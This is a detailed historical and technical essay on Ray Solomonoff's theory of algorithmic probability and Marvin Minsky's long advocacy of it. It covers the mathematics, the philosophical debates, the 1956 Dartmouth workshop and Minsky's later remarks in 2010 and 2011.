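# Marvin Minsky's championing of Ray Solomonoff's algorithmic probability

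## What is algorithmic probability?

Algorithmic probability is a general theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) first published in 1960. It defines how likely each continuation of any body of data is. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was a close friend of Solomonoff's for more than half a century. Grace Solomonoff (2026) writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that her husband and Minsky first met at a conference in 1952. In 2010 Minsky called the theory the most important discovery since the logician Kurt Gödel's work, and said that everybody should learn it.

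Solomonoff studied inductive inference, which means drawing conclusions about unseen cases from observed ones. He reduced it to estimating how likely each possible continuation of a sequence of symbols is, given the first part. This restriction excludes little, since a weather record, a text or a series of experimental results can all be written as a string of 0s and 1s. The traditional method of counting past cases and taking a ratio fails when there are few cases. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, gave the example of someone who has crossed a street twice without being hit by a car and who, by this method, would have to conclude that the danger is zero.

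Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, works with small samples, but it requires a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive, and it does not supply one. Solomonoff proposed algorithmic probability as a prior that would work in every case. Prediction with that prior is called Solomonoff induction.

### Programs as hypotheses

The theory uses computer programs as hypotheses. They run on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The theory uses a version that reads a stream of input bits and prints a stream of output bits, never erasing what it has printed. A program is a string of input bits. A program whose output begins with the data observed so far is one possible explanation of how those data arose, and the output that follows is its prediction.

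Now let the machine read random bits, one fair coin flip after another. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), since every further bit halves it. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Adding up all the ways in which that can happen gives the formula

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

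where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. One detail prevents double counting. A program that prints x still does so when further bits follow it, so the sum takes in only what Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, his last paper, called minimal codes: programs that no longer print x once they lose their final bit. Prediction is then a matter of division. The probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x).

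The formula combines two old maxims. Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation, and the formula gives a program ten bits longer than another about a thousandth of the weight. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and the formula's sum includes every program that does. In his 1960 report, as Grace Solomonoff quotes it, Solomonoff starts with the shortest description alone, as Occam's razor suggests, and then remarks that if several descriptions exist, each should have some weight.

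An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the data so far are 0101 and that only three programs fit.

| What the program prints | Length | Weight | Next symbol | Share of weight after 0101 | Share after 01010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01, repeated forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 8/11 | 8/9 |
| 0101, then 1s forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 2/11 | none |
| 0101, then 0s forever | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/9 |

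The weights are 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64, so M(0101) is 11/64. The programs that predict 0 have a combined weight of 9/64, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 9/11, or about 82 percent. If a 0 appears, the five-bit program is eliminated. The other two keep their weights, but the total falls to 9/64, so the three-bit program's share rises from 8/11 to 8/9. The two remaining programs differ on the following symbol. The three-bit program predicts 1, so that symbol is 1 with probability 8/9. If a 1 had appeared instead of the 0, only the five-bit program would have remained.

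On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs produce any given string x, and some of them print nothing after it. The probabilities of the two possible continuations of x can therefore add up to less than 1. Vitanyi (2010), in *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes that Solomonoff proposed a rescaling in 1964 to correct this and worked it out in 1978.

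The theory also covers data that is partly random. In an equivalent form, M is a weighted average of predictors that give probabilities instead of single symbols. Each predictor's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data already seen. Vitanyi gives the example of a sequence whose odd-numbered bits are coin flips and whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of pi. With more data, the predictions approach certainty for the digits of pi and a probability of one half for the coin flips.

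### Kolmogorov complexity and the division of credit

The length of the shortest program that produces a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is 3 bits for 0101 in the example. A forecaster who used only the three-bit program would give a probability of 1, instead of 9/11, to the next bit being 0, and would have no hypothesis left if it were 1. For a whole string, however, complexity and algorithmic probability are closely related, because the shortest program contributes the largest term of the sum. Leonid Levin, a student of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, showed that the negative logarithm of M(x) equals the complexity of x up to a logarithmic term.

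The remaining terms can matter for prediction. Solomonoff compared his sum with minimum description length, a statistical method that keeps only the best model of the data. The two give about the same predictions when one model is much better than the rest, but he argued that minimum description length is too confident when several models are nearly as good as each other. He saw a larger advantage in keeping the theories it would discard, so that they are available when the previously best theory fails on a new problem.

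Solomonoff had the idea of complexity first, as a by-product of his prior. He described the prior, and its use of program length, in a February 1960 report for the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A longer but still informal account followed in two parts in 1964. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) warned that it held few rigorous results, and Levin supplied the exact mathematics around 1970. Kolmogorov published his own definition of complexity in 1965, having reached it in 1963 and 1964 without knowing Solomonoff's work. He was interested in the information content and randomness of individual strings, not in prediction. According to Vitanyi, Solomonoff's papers drew little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968. Later in the 1960s, Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at program length and, like Kolmogorov,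 used it to define what makes a string random. Only Solomonoff developed the prior over sequences and used it in Bayes' rule. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, counts all three men as independent founders of algorithmic information theory, the study of descriptions by program length.

### The choice of machine

Program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs, so the theory measures them on a fixed reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. If U and V are universal machines, some translator program of length c makes U behave like V. Adding the translator to the front of any program for V gives a program for U, so complexity on U exceeds complexity on V by at most c bits. The same holds in the other direction with another constant, and neither constant depends on the data. For algorithmic probability,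 the added constant in length becomes a constant factor of at most 2^c.

A thousand-bit translator hardly matters for a million-bit string, but for a short string it can greatly change the probabilities. If the first two programs in the example exchanged lengths, so that "0101, then 1s forever" took three bits and the alternating pattern took five, the probability of a 0 would fall from 9/11 to 3/11. The theorem allows a machine built that way. Sterkenburg notes that, even with long data, for any two reference machines there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

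Solomonoff at first thought this dependence was a serious flaw and looked for a neutral machine. He eventually gave up the search, and in his late papers he treated the choice of machine as a forecaster's way of including what he already knows. That is a reasonable way to do Bayesian analysis, but it means abandoning the hope of a single prior that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

### The convergence theorem

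In 1978 Solomonoff proved the result on which the theory's reputation mainly rests. Suppose that a source μ generates an infinite binary sequence, and that some program can calculate μ's probabilities to any desired precision. The source may be random; only its probabilities have to be computable. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the true probability under μ, and square it. The expected sum of these squares, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

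½ · ln 2 · k, or about 0.35k,

where k is the complexity of μ, the number of bits the reference machine needs to describe it. The expectation is an average over the sequences that μ itself would generate.

The proof uses the fact that μ is one of the predictors in the weighted average, with a weight of about 2^(−k), so M(x) is always at least 2^(−k) times the probability that μ gives to x. If each predictor is scored by its log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then M's total exceeds μ's by at most k bits on any sequence. A standard inequality converts this bound on the excess log loss into a bound on squared error, which introduces the factor of half of ln 2.

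For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 35. On average, fewer than 3,500 of the infinitely many predictions can miss the true probability by 0.1 or more. Solomonoff knew of no other model of induction nearly as good. But the bound limits only the total squared error, not when the errors occur, and k can be large. Solomonoff ran into this problem in the 1990s, when he started a company to predict stock prices with his theories. Vitanyi reports that he dropped it because "convergence was not fast enough."

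### Incomputability

No program can calculate M(x) exactly. It would have to find every program whose output begins with x, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, a result now called the halting problem. For the same reason, no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped printing will later print the rest of x.

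A procedure can approximate M(x) by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on. Whenever a program prints x, the procedure adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never goes down, and in the limit it reaches M(x), so mathematicians say that M is computable from below. However, the procedure does not show at any stage how much weight is still missing.

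Predictions improve less steadily because they are ratios of two such totals. Suppose the search in the example finds the three-bit program first, then the five-bit and then the six-bit. The estimated probability of a 0 starts at 1, drops to 4/5 and rises to 9/11. More computing time eventually brings the estimate to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

Solomonoff replied that a good enough predictor has to be incomputable. He called a method complete if it is sure to find any describable regularity in the data, and he gave a short proof that no computable method is complete. For any computable predictor, one can build an endless sequence by repeatedly calculating which symbol the predictor considers more likely to come next and writing down the other one. The predictor's error is at least one half at every step, yet the sequence follows a simple rule that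 a program can carry out, so a complete method would have learned it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who had taught Solomonoff at Chicago and wanted a logic of induction. Putnam concluded that no universal method exists. Solomonoff instead gave up computability to keep completeness, and he called incomputability a feature rather than a bug.

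For practical purposes he recommended approximations, and compared the task to finding the shortest tour through many cities. Nobody can say how far a tour is from the best one, but people can tell which of two tours is shorter and use that one. Similarly, a forecaster can compare two sets of programs by their total weight and test predictions on held-out data.

The proof is sound, and it also applies to the approximations, since each is a computable method and therefore incomplete. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses this to pose a dilemma for defenders of the theory. They answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that different machines agree in the long run, and the worry about incomputability by pointing to approximations. But two computable approximations need not agree in the long run, so defenders cannot rely on both answers at once.

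### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Many writers have taken the convergence theorem as support for Occam's razor. Predictors based on algorithmic probability favor simplicity, in that they prefer continuations with short programs, and the theorem shows that these predictors approach the truth in nearly every case of interest. These writers therefore argue that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) make the broad case for the theory and say it arguably solves the problem of formalizing optimal induction. Marcus Hutter also based AIXI, an idealized agent, on the theory.

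Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, objects that the argument assumes what it should prove. He starts from a theorem that Hutter and two colleagues published in 2013. It concerns effective sources, meaning those whose probabilities a program can at least approach from below. According to the theorem, the predictors based on algorithmic probability, one for each reference machine, are exactly the Bayesian averages over all effective sources with effective weights. Described this way, the predictors have no special bias toward simplicity. They share the assumption that an effective source produced the data.

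Any Bayesian average converges on the true source if it gives that source a positive weight w, and its expected excess log loss is then at most −log₂ w. This holds for every countable list of sources and any positive weights, including weights unrelated to program length. The grand argument therefore shows only that predictors which assume an effective source do well when the source is effective. "We got out what we put in, after all," Sterkenburg writes. A defender can point out that M still learns simple sources sooner, but a forecaster who gave extra weight to some other family of sources would learn those sooner. Faster learning is therefore a reason to favor simplicity only for someone who already expects the world to be simple.

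Sterkenburg also sketched the best answer to his own objection, which is to assume that prediction methods are computable, rather than that the world is. This is much more plausible, since every prediction method people can design is plausibly an algorithm, while there is little reason to insist that nature is computable. The log-loss argument doesn't require a true source. On any sequence, M's total loss exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most a constant, roughly the length of that predictor's description. M would then do about as well as the best method anyone could devise, whether or not the world is computable. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had similarly defended induction by arguing that it succeeds if any method does.

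By 2026 Sterkenburg had concluded that this answer fails as well. If only computable methods count as possible, M outperforms a class of methods to which it does not belong. Relaxing the rule to admit whatever a program can approach from below would include M's values for whole strings but not its predictions, which are ratios whose estimates can rise and fall during the search. If the rule is relaxed again to admit those predictions, Putnam's construction produces a sequence to defeat each candidate in the larger class. The inequality still holds, so M remains a standard for judging computable predictors. It gives little help in choosing among them, because every approximation that someone can run loses the guarantee.

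Solomonoff put little weight on philosophical justification. In a 1997 abstract, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he wrote that whether his methods agree with intuitions about induction is a peripheral issue, and that the main question is "Do they work?" The convergence theorem shows that the ideal predictor works if the source of the data is computable. The only evidence that an approximation works is its record on actual data.

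## How did Solomonoff influence Minsky's early work?

Minsky was developing theories of how neural networks might learn when he met Solomonoff in 1952. A neural network is a set of simple units, modeled on nerve cells, that learns as the connections between the units change. Minsky wrote his Princeton doctoral thesis on the subject in 1954 and then became a Junior Fellow at Harvard. By 1953 Solomonoff had published three papers on neural networks, two of them with Anatol Rapoport, one of his teachers at Chicago. Solomonoff worked in New York and often visited Minsky in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

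At first Solomonoff learned from Minsky. Grace Solomonoff writes that Minsky and the mathematician John McCarthy introduced him to Turing machines, which he called "a real revelation". Results in formal logic that had baffled him became clear once he could think of them as results about machines. In 1960 he defined algorithmic probability using a universal Turing machine.

Ray Solomonoff's widow, Grace, is the main historian of his friendship with Minsky. She met Ray in 1969, so for the 1950s she relies on letters, notes that he and others took, and interviews from decades later. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, she calls her account a "Ray's eye view" of that summer.

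### The "best buy" letter

In September 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Labs and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what McCarthy had named "artificial intelligence". On March 9, 1956 Minsky wrote to the other three organizers and recommended Solomonoff as a "best buy".

In the part of the letter that Grace Solomonoff quotes, Minsky wrote that Solomonoff "incessantly fills notebooks" with summaries of his own and other people's ideas, including ideas he might disagree with. Minsky thought that if Solomonoff attended, most of the project's report might get written without extra effort, and that "on this ground alone" he would be a great asset. The phrase suggests that Minsky saw other grounds as well, but the letter is weak evidence that he had already adopted Solomonoff's ideas about induction.

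The workshop ran for about eight weeks, from June 18 to August 17. Most participants came briefly, and according to Grace Solomonoff only her husband, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for all of it. Independent sources support her account of her husband's attendance. According to his obituary in the IEEE Information Theory Society Newsletter (2011), he was there for the whole summer, and Trenchard More, who took attendance for two weeks, thought Solomonoff was present even more often than Minsky. More listed both men at the sessions of July 23 to 26, and Solomonoff but not Minsky in the week before.

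### A machine that learns from worked examples

Solomonoff wrote 175 pages on induction that summer and condensed them into a paper, which he passed around. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956) describes a machine that learns simple operations from correctly worked examples. Each example is a grid of seven rows and ten columns, and each square holds a symbol such as 0, 1, = or ~, or a space. Nobody tells the machine what the symbols mean. In some examples, a row begins with = and the row below repeats its digits, as in 1001 above 1001. In others, the row begins with ~ and the row below changes each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0, as in 0101 above 1010. The machine then receives a grid with some squares missing and has to fill them in.

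It predicts using small patterns that Solomonoff called n-grams. An n-gram is an arrangement of n symbols in fixed positions relative to each other, one of which is the symbol to predict. One useful three-symbol pattern has = followed by 1, with a predicted 1 below that 1. This pattern works only beside the equals sign, but a four-symbol pattern can make predictions further along the row. If a 1 stands above a 1, and the next symbol in the upper row is 0, the pattern predicts a 0 below it, because the first pair is enough to show that the lower row is a copy.

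Finding patterns worth testing is harder than testing them, so Solomonoff's machine builds new patterns from ones that have worked before. It joins useful patterns into a larger one to test, using a template that fixes where each pattern goes relative to the others. Solomonoff called this template a structure. The machine also makes new templates by changing old ones slightly, for instance by moving one element to a neighboring square or rotating the whole template. Solomonoff believed that people learn in much the same way, trying methods that succeeded before and combining them when they fail. He called the choice of combinations the critical problem in all problem solving and induction.

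To decide what to combine, the machine keeps a score for every pattern and template, which Solomonoff called its utility. A new pattern starts with an estimate that comes from the utilities of its parts. In the simpler of his two versions, the machine then revises the estimate by the formula

U = (C + W·U₀) / (τ + W),

where U₀ is the starting estimate, W is the weight of that estimate, τ is the number of missing squares the machine has met so far, and C is the number of those squares to which the pattern applied. Take a pattern with a starting estimate of 0.2 and a weight of 10. If it applies to 20 of the first 40 missing squares, its utility is 22/50, or 0.44, which is already close to its observed rate of 0.5. A single wrong prediction reduces a pattern's utility to zero. When two patterns with clean records disagree, the machine divides the probability between them according to how often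 each has occurred. If one has occurred nine times and the other seven, their predictions get probabilities of 9/16 and 7/16.

This design already had a prior and a rule for revising it, but the prior came from the past success of a pattern's parts, not from program length. The design existed only on paper, though Solomonoff gave almost enough detail for a programmer to write it. He warned that the machine could learn only the most elementary operations. Because one counterexample eliminates a pattern, an error in the worked examples could do lasting damage, so he planned a version that would answer with probabilities and tolerate mistakes. He expected later versions to prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English. In comments he later added to the manuscript, he noted serious difficulties with the model, and in 1980 he guessed that most of them came from how it calculated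 utilities.

### The talk of July 10

Solomonoff presented the idea on July 10 to an audience that included Minsky, McCarthy, Shannon and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. Grace Solomonoff describes their reactions, drawing on his notes. Shannon proposed simulating the machine by hand. McCarthy worried about how long some of its searches would take. Minsky was happy to add many ad hoc mechanisms if they proved useful, but Solomonoff strongly disagreed.

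An ad hoc mechanism is one that a programmer adds to help with a particular kind of problem. Solomonoff thought this defeated the purpose, because he wanted to work lightly on many problems that people can solve and find out what they have in common. He complained that his colleagues put too much effort into difficulties peculiar to one set of problems. In early July Minsky had written about a machine for proving theorems of logic and said it was meant for much broader classes of problems. Solomonoff noted in the margin that it sounded "suitable mainly for well-defined problems".

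Minsky cared more about getting a machine to solve something hard. On August 13 he led a discussion of a program that would prove theorems in plane geometry by drawing diagrams, which would suggest intermediate theorems to try. Solomonoff thought Minsky's main aim was to study heuristics, the shortcuts and rules of thumb that make a search manageable, and eventually to generalize about them to find ways of inventing new ones. So both men hoped to find general principles, but Minsky was willing to collect special tricks first.

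Solomonoff left the workshop unimpressed. In his private summary, he listed learning "how poor most thought in this field is" among the workshop's benefits. He also conceded that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working on more and more interesting special problems.

### Who turned Minsky toward symbols?

In March 2010, a few months after Solomonoff's death, Minsky wrote a note for his memorial pages, which Grace Solomonoff quotes. He recalled that none of his early theories about neural networks had seemed likely to lead to "high-level kinds of idea". Then Solomonoff showed him his early work on symbolic inductive inference, and these ideas "completely replaced my older approach". He added that they were the start of many later steps toward artificial intelligence.

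Minsky adopted symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols and rules rather than adjusting the connections of a neural network. Histories of the field usually credit Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with this turn. With J. C. Shaw, they had spent many months on the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems by rearranging symbols, using heuristics to guide the search. Newell and Simon presented it at Dartmouth, followed it with the more ambitious General Problem Solver, and eventually won the Turing Award.

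Grace Solomonoff accepts this account for the field as a whole. She calls Newell and Simon by far the most influential Dartmouth participants in bringing about the shift to symbols. She says her husband, Ray, had no effect on them, although Simon remembered Ray's paper as "a very imaginative proposal". But she claims that Ray changed Minsky's mind and influenced the rest of the field mainly through Minsky. She adds that hardly anyone noticed this influence, and that Ray didn't notice it either.

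The dates are compatible with influence from either Solomonoff or the Logic Theorist. Minsky was writing about neural networks in 1954, and by December 1956 he had finished a report on heuristics for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In between, he encountered both Solomonoff's paper and the Logic Theorist in one summer. The talk of July 10 cannot have changed his direction by itself, because he was already writing about his logic machine several days earlier. If Solomonoff was responsible, their important conversations must have come before the talk, which is plausible because the two friends had known each other for four years.

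Minsky also told the historian Pamela McCorduck that he had taken Newell and Simon's work rather casually because he had already sketched a search procedure for his geometry machine and simulated it by hand in an hour or so. This makes it less likely that Newell and Simon converted him, but it doesn't show that Solomonoff did, since the geometry machine was Minsky's own idea.

Minsky's memorial note may overstate Solomonoff's influence, since such notes tend to be generous and he wrote it 54 years after the event. But he was describing his own change of mind, he was specific about which ideas replaced which, and he said much the same in 2011. It seems most likely that he already doubted neural networks and that Solomonoff showed him in detail how a machine might form new ideas by recombining symbols. Newell and Simon may still deserve most of the credit for persuading everyone else.

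### From the Dartmouth paper to program lengths

Solomonoff, meanwhile, pursued the question that opened his workshop outline, "What is probability?" During the summer, he asked how to extrapolate a long sequence of symbols that described events in the real world, and McCarthy gave him a clue the next day. McCarthy told him to imagine opening a door in an old house and finding a computer printing that sequence. He asked whether Solomonoff wouldn't trust the computer to get the next symbol right once it had printed all the known ones. The idea was to use a program that reproduces the data as a guide to what follows, and Solomonoff wrote at the time that it might work.

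Calvin Mooers of the Zator Company saw the Dartmouth paper at a symposium at MIT in September 1956 and hired Solomonoff, on a government contract, to think about inductive inference machines. Solomonoff moved to Cambridge. There, as Grace Solomonoff recounts, he extended the linguist Noam Chomsky's formal grammars, which sort strings into sentences and non-sentences, to give each string a probability of being a sentence. This work led to the February 1960 report in which he weighted programs by their length.

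### Minsky's survey of 1961

Minsky soon described both the grammars and the program weights in print. His survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published in the January 1961 *Proceedings of the IRE*, divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He discussed Solomonoff under induction, where he imagined a machine that spends time in a complex environment and then has to describe its regularities, predict what will happen next, or predict the result of an experiment.

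Minsky began by writing that no system of inductive inference can work well "in all possible universes". But he added that once someone specifies a universe, or a collection of universes, and a criterion of success, the problem becomes "technical rather than philosophical". Solomonoff's later convergence theorem fits this description, since it assumes a computable source and measures success by total squared error.

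Minsky discussed only one of the many approaches to induction, the one that "currently seems to us the most promising". This was Solomonoff's "grammatical induction" schemes, for which he cited three papers Solomonoff had produced between 1957 and 1959. The method starts with a collection of statements, some labeled "good" and some labeled "bad". The machine looks for a fairly simple grammar that allows the good statements and excludes the bad ones, then uses it to generate more. As an invented example, suppose that ab, aabb and aaabbb are good, while aab and ba are bad. One simple rule is to start with ab and add an a in front and a b behind as often as desired. The rule separates the two groups, and it also generates aaaabbbb, which is probably good too. Minsky argued that a simple rule which separates the known cases is likely to be useful beyond them. If the rule fails on new data, the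 machine can try small changes to it.

He then observed that finding an efficient grammar is much the same problem as finding an efficient encoding of the data, or a program for it, because each requires finding the regularities and using them to abbreviate. From there he turned to the February 1960 report and outlined its method of prediction, which assigns weights, "perhaps by length", to the programs that reproduce the data.

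Minsky was more guarded about this theory than about the grammars. He wrote that it had "some obvious defects" but might point toward a systematic mathematical treatment of how to discover regularities. The one difficulty he explained was the choice of computer. The predictions would be of interest only if someone could show that they were to some extent independent of the machine, and it was "not yet clear precisely what form such a result will take". The invariance theorem is the kind of result he was asking for.

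Solomonoff's ideas played only a small part in Minsky's overall plan. Most of the rest of the survey concerns heuristics, with the programs of Newell, Shaw and Simon among the main examples. In a footnote, Minsky predicted that neural networks with little initial structure would never rival deliberately designed programs at solving problems. He was equally firm that "all simple, unitary notions" of how to build an intelligent machine would fail once problems became moderately difficult. He expected intelligence to come from complex combinations of many devices. For the same reason, he had been willing to add ad hoc mechanisms to Solomonoff's machine in 1956.

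### The 1962 paper and the question of first publication

Minsky returned to the theory in "Problems of Formulation for Artificial Intelligence", a paper he contributed to a symposium that the American Mathematical Society held in New York from April 5 to 8, 1961. It appeared the following year in the proceedings, *Mathematical Problems in the Biological Sciences*, edited by Bellman (1962), between a paper on self-reproducing machines and one on protein synthesis.

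In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a survey article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, Chaitin (1977) reprinted Minsky's account of the theory and wrote that, to his knowledge, it was the first publication of the field's ideas. In the reprinted passage, Minsky describes predicting with the simplest program that fits the data and adds that, more generally, one could weight the predictions of all such programs.

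Minsky could now say much more about the choice of computer. He pointed out that it can determine which of two particular strings counts as simpler, but that it cannot matter much for long data, because a fixed prefix makes one universal machine imitate another. This is the central idea of the invariance theorem, although Minsky offered it as an intuition that still needed formal treatment. He also foresaw overwhelming computational difficulties. He concluded that a practical induction machine would have to use heuristics, because no general method can recognize the shortest description of a string.

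This progress likely came from Solomonoff himself. The *Proceedings of the IRE* received Minsky's survey on October 24, 1960. Grace Solomonoff traces the argument for machine independence to the revised Zator report, which came out that November.

Those reports also show that Chaitin was right only in a narrow sense. Solomonoff had described his theory in February 1960, two years before Minsky's paper was published. According to *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, an entry in an online history of information, he also presented it that year at a conference at Caltech. Chaitin may not have known of the company's technical reports, which had a limited readership, or may not have counted them as publications. Even without them, Minsky's own survey of January 1961 predates the paper Chaitin named and contains the essential idea of weighting programs by length. The 1962 paper has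 a better claim to being the first account outside a technical report of why the choice of machine matters less for long data. Solomonoff's own journal articles on the theory did not appear until 1964.

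## What did Minsky say about the theory late in life?

Minsky made his best-known statement about algorithmic probability at a public discussion in New York on June 4, 2010, almost half a century after his 1962 paper. Solomonoff had died six months earlier, on December 7, 2009 (Gács and Vitányi, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, 2011). Minsky praised the theory twice more in 2011, in a filmed interview and among friends, but he told the friends he wasn't sure it was worth pursuing.

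### The festival panel

Minsky was speaking at the World Science Festival's *The Limits of Understanding*, a program about Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. He shared the stage with the philosopher and novelist Rebecca Newberger Goldstein, the astrophysicist Mario Livio and Chaitin. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Paul Nurse moderated. Barone's (2010) report for *Discover* magazine, *World Science Festival*, described a packed house and a conversation that jumped from Gödel's proof to evolution and consciousness. Minsky insisted that "consciousness" is a catch-all term for 26 distinct problems about the mind. At about that point, Nurse said he was "giving up" on controlling the discussion.

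Minsky brought up algorithmic probability at the very end. Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017) published their own transcription of his remarks in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*. He called the theory "the most important discovery since Gödel", credited it to Chaitin, Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, and described it as a fundamental new account of how to make predictions from experience. He called it beautiful and said "everybody should learn it". Its one problem, he said, was that "you cannot actually calculate what this theory predicts", because that would take an infinite amount of work. But he thought it should be possible to make practical approximations that would give "better predictions than anything we have today". He concluded that everybody should learn all about that and "spend the rest of their lives working ...".

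Minsky probably measured the theory against Gödel because Gödel was the subject of the evening. Taken literally, the ranking puts algorithmic probability above Turing's universal machine of 1936, which is used to define the theory. Minsky may not have had that comparison in mind. Five months later, in NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview for American public television, he traced the ambitions of early AI to Turing's paper.

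Minsky also gave Chaitin generous credit by naming him first, perhaps out of courtesy to a fellow panelist. In 1961 Minsky had presented the theory as Solomonoff's, and the prediction method he was now praising was Solomonoff's alone.

Minsky was right that algorithmic probability is incomputable. His claim about approximations was a conjecture, since he named no method and offered no evidence. It was also more hopeful than his 1962 paper, in which he warned of overwhelming computational difficulties.

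On his web page about algorithmic information theory, Marcus Hutter quotes a shorter version of the remark, which keeps the ranking, the praise and the closing advice but cuts the problem and the approximations. In the full version, the advice comes straight after the sentence about approximations, so Minsky more likely meant that everybody should devote their lives to those than to the theory itself, which the shorter version seems to recommend. Chaitin understood him that way. In a 2021 interview with the engineer Robert J. Marks, excerpted in Mind Matters' *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?*, Chaitin said that the remark had surprised him. He recalled Minsky advising everybody to look for practical approximations to "this impossible task".

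### The date of the panel

The panel took place on June 4, 2010. The World Science Festival's *the limits of understanding* (2021), a reposted description of the video, gives that as the original program date. Barone's report, which *Discover* published on June 8, 2010, confirms it by placing the same four panelists on "Friday evening", which was June 4. Two wrong dates are also in circulation. Zenil and colleagues date the remark to December 14, 2014, and Chaitin remembered the panel as taking place about a year before Minsky died, which would mean about 2015. The festival may have put the video online years later, in which case Zenil and colleagues could have mistaken the posting date for the event date.

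Minsky voiced his doubts about the theory in 2011, after his high praise for it. Misdating the praise to 2014 makes it his latest known comment on the theory, so he seems to have overcome those doubts.

### The interview of January 2011

The television producer Christopher Sykes interviewed Minsky between January 29 and 31, 2011, for Web of Stories, a website of filmed recollections. In one segment, *Why I changed from bottom-up to top-down thinking*, Minsky recalled that his doctoral thesis ended with some theory about a machine that would collect experience and predict what was likely to happen next. He then decided that this approach was a wrong way to think about thinking. Solomonoff, he said, had started working on the same problem with completely different ideas from probability theory and Turing's universal machines.

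Minsky summarized Solomonoff's idea as finding "the simplest Turing machine that will produce a certain phenomenon". He said nobody knew a systematic way to find that machine and that doing so might be impossible, but he still called the idea "a wonderfully important idea about the foundations of probability" and about how to build very intelligent machines. After getting this insight from Solomonoff, he said, "I stopped working on neural nets entirely".

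This memory can't be right as it stands, because Minsky had turned to heuristics by December 1956 and Solomonoff's theory dates from 1960. Minsky wasn't sure whether Solomonoff had begun the theory in 1954 or 1956 and said he would have to look it up, but neither year fits. The machine that Solomonoff described in 1956 used neither Turing machines nor program length.

Minsky seems to have conflated the paper that changed his direction in 1956 with the theory he admired from 1960 on. His March 2010 memorial note is more accurate, because in it he credits Solomonoff's "early ideas" about symbolic inductive inference. The interview is good evidence of what he thought of the theory in 2011, but poor evidence that the theory turned him away from neural networks.

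His summary also mentions only the simplest program and leaves out the weighted sum, which is half of the theory. He had described the weighting of many programs in 1961 and 1962, so he was probably simplifying for a general audience. But anyone who learned the theory from the interview would have learned something closer to minimum description length, which keeps only the best model.

The interview is more informative about why Minsky valued the idea. He had come to see neural networks as a "bottom-up approach". He thought a designer should first form a clear idea of how an intelligent machine should behave, then work out what machinery could produce that behavior, and only at the end of a long process ask how neurons could do the job. Algorithmic probability suits the first step because it defines what an ideal predictor would do and leaves open what machinery could approximate it.

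### The round table of 2011

That year, Minsky discussed Solomonoff's Dartmouth paper with a group that included his wife Gloria, the computer scientists Peter Gács, Ed Fredkin and Cynthia Solomon, and Solomonoff's nephew Alex. Charles Bennett joined by Skype. Grace Solomonoff, who was also there, quotes Minsky at length in her history of the workshop. She gives the year but not the month, so the conversation may have come before or after the January interview.

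With the paper in front of him, Minsky got the chronology right. He said the paper was "full of these little N-grams" and had led him to switch from neural networks to symbolic ideas. Neural networks, he said, "just learned by computing correlations between things", whereas Solomonoff considered what different rearrangements of symbols might mean. Minsky thought progress was rapid in the 1960s and 1970s because everybody he knew was working on symbolic reasoning and representation. In the 1980s, people began going back to statistical learning. He compared the AI of 2011 to the work of Ivan Pavlov and John Watson, who studied conditioning early in the twentieth century.

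Minsky then turned to what he called Solomonoff's "more beautiful mathematical theory". It seemed to him that this general theory of induction "solves lots of philosophical problems" and had more or less ended 3,000 years of speculation about the nature of meaning and information. But he added, "I'm not sure that it's a good line to pursue." He finished by proposing to republish Solomonoff's old paper, "An Inductive Inference Machine", as a tour de force.

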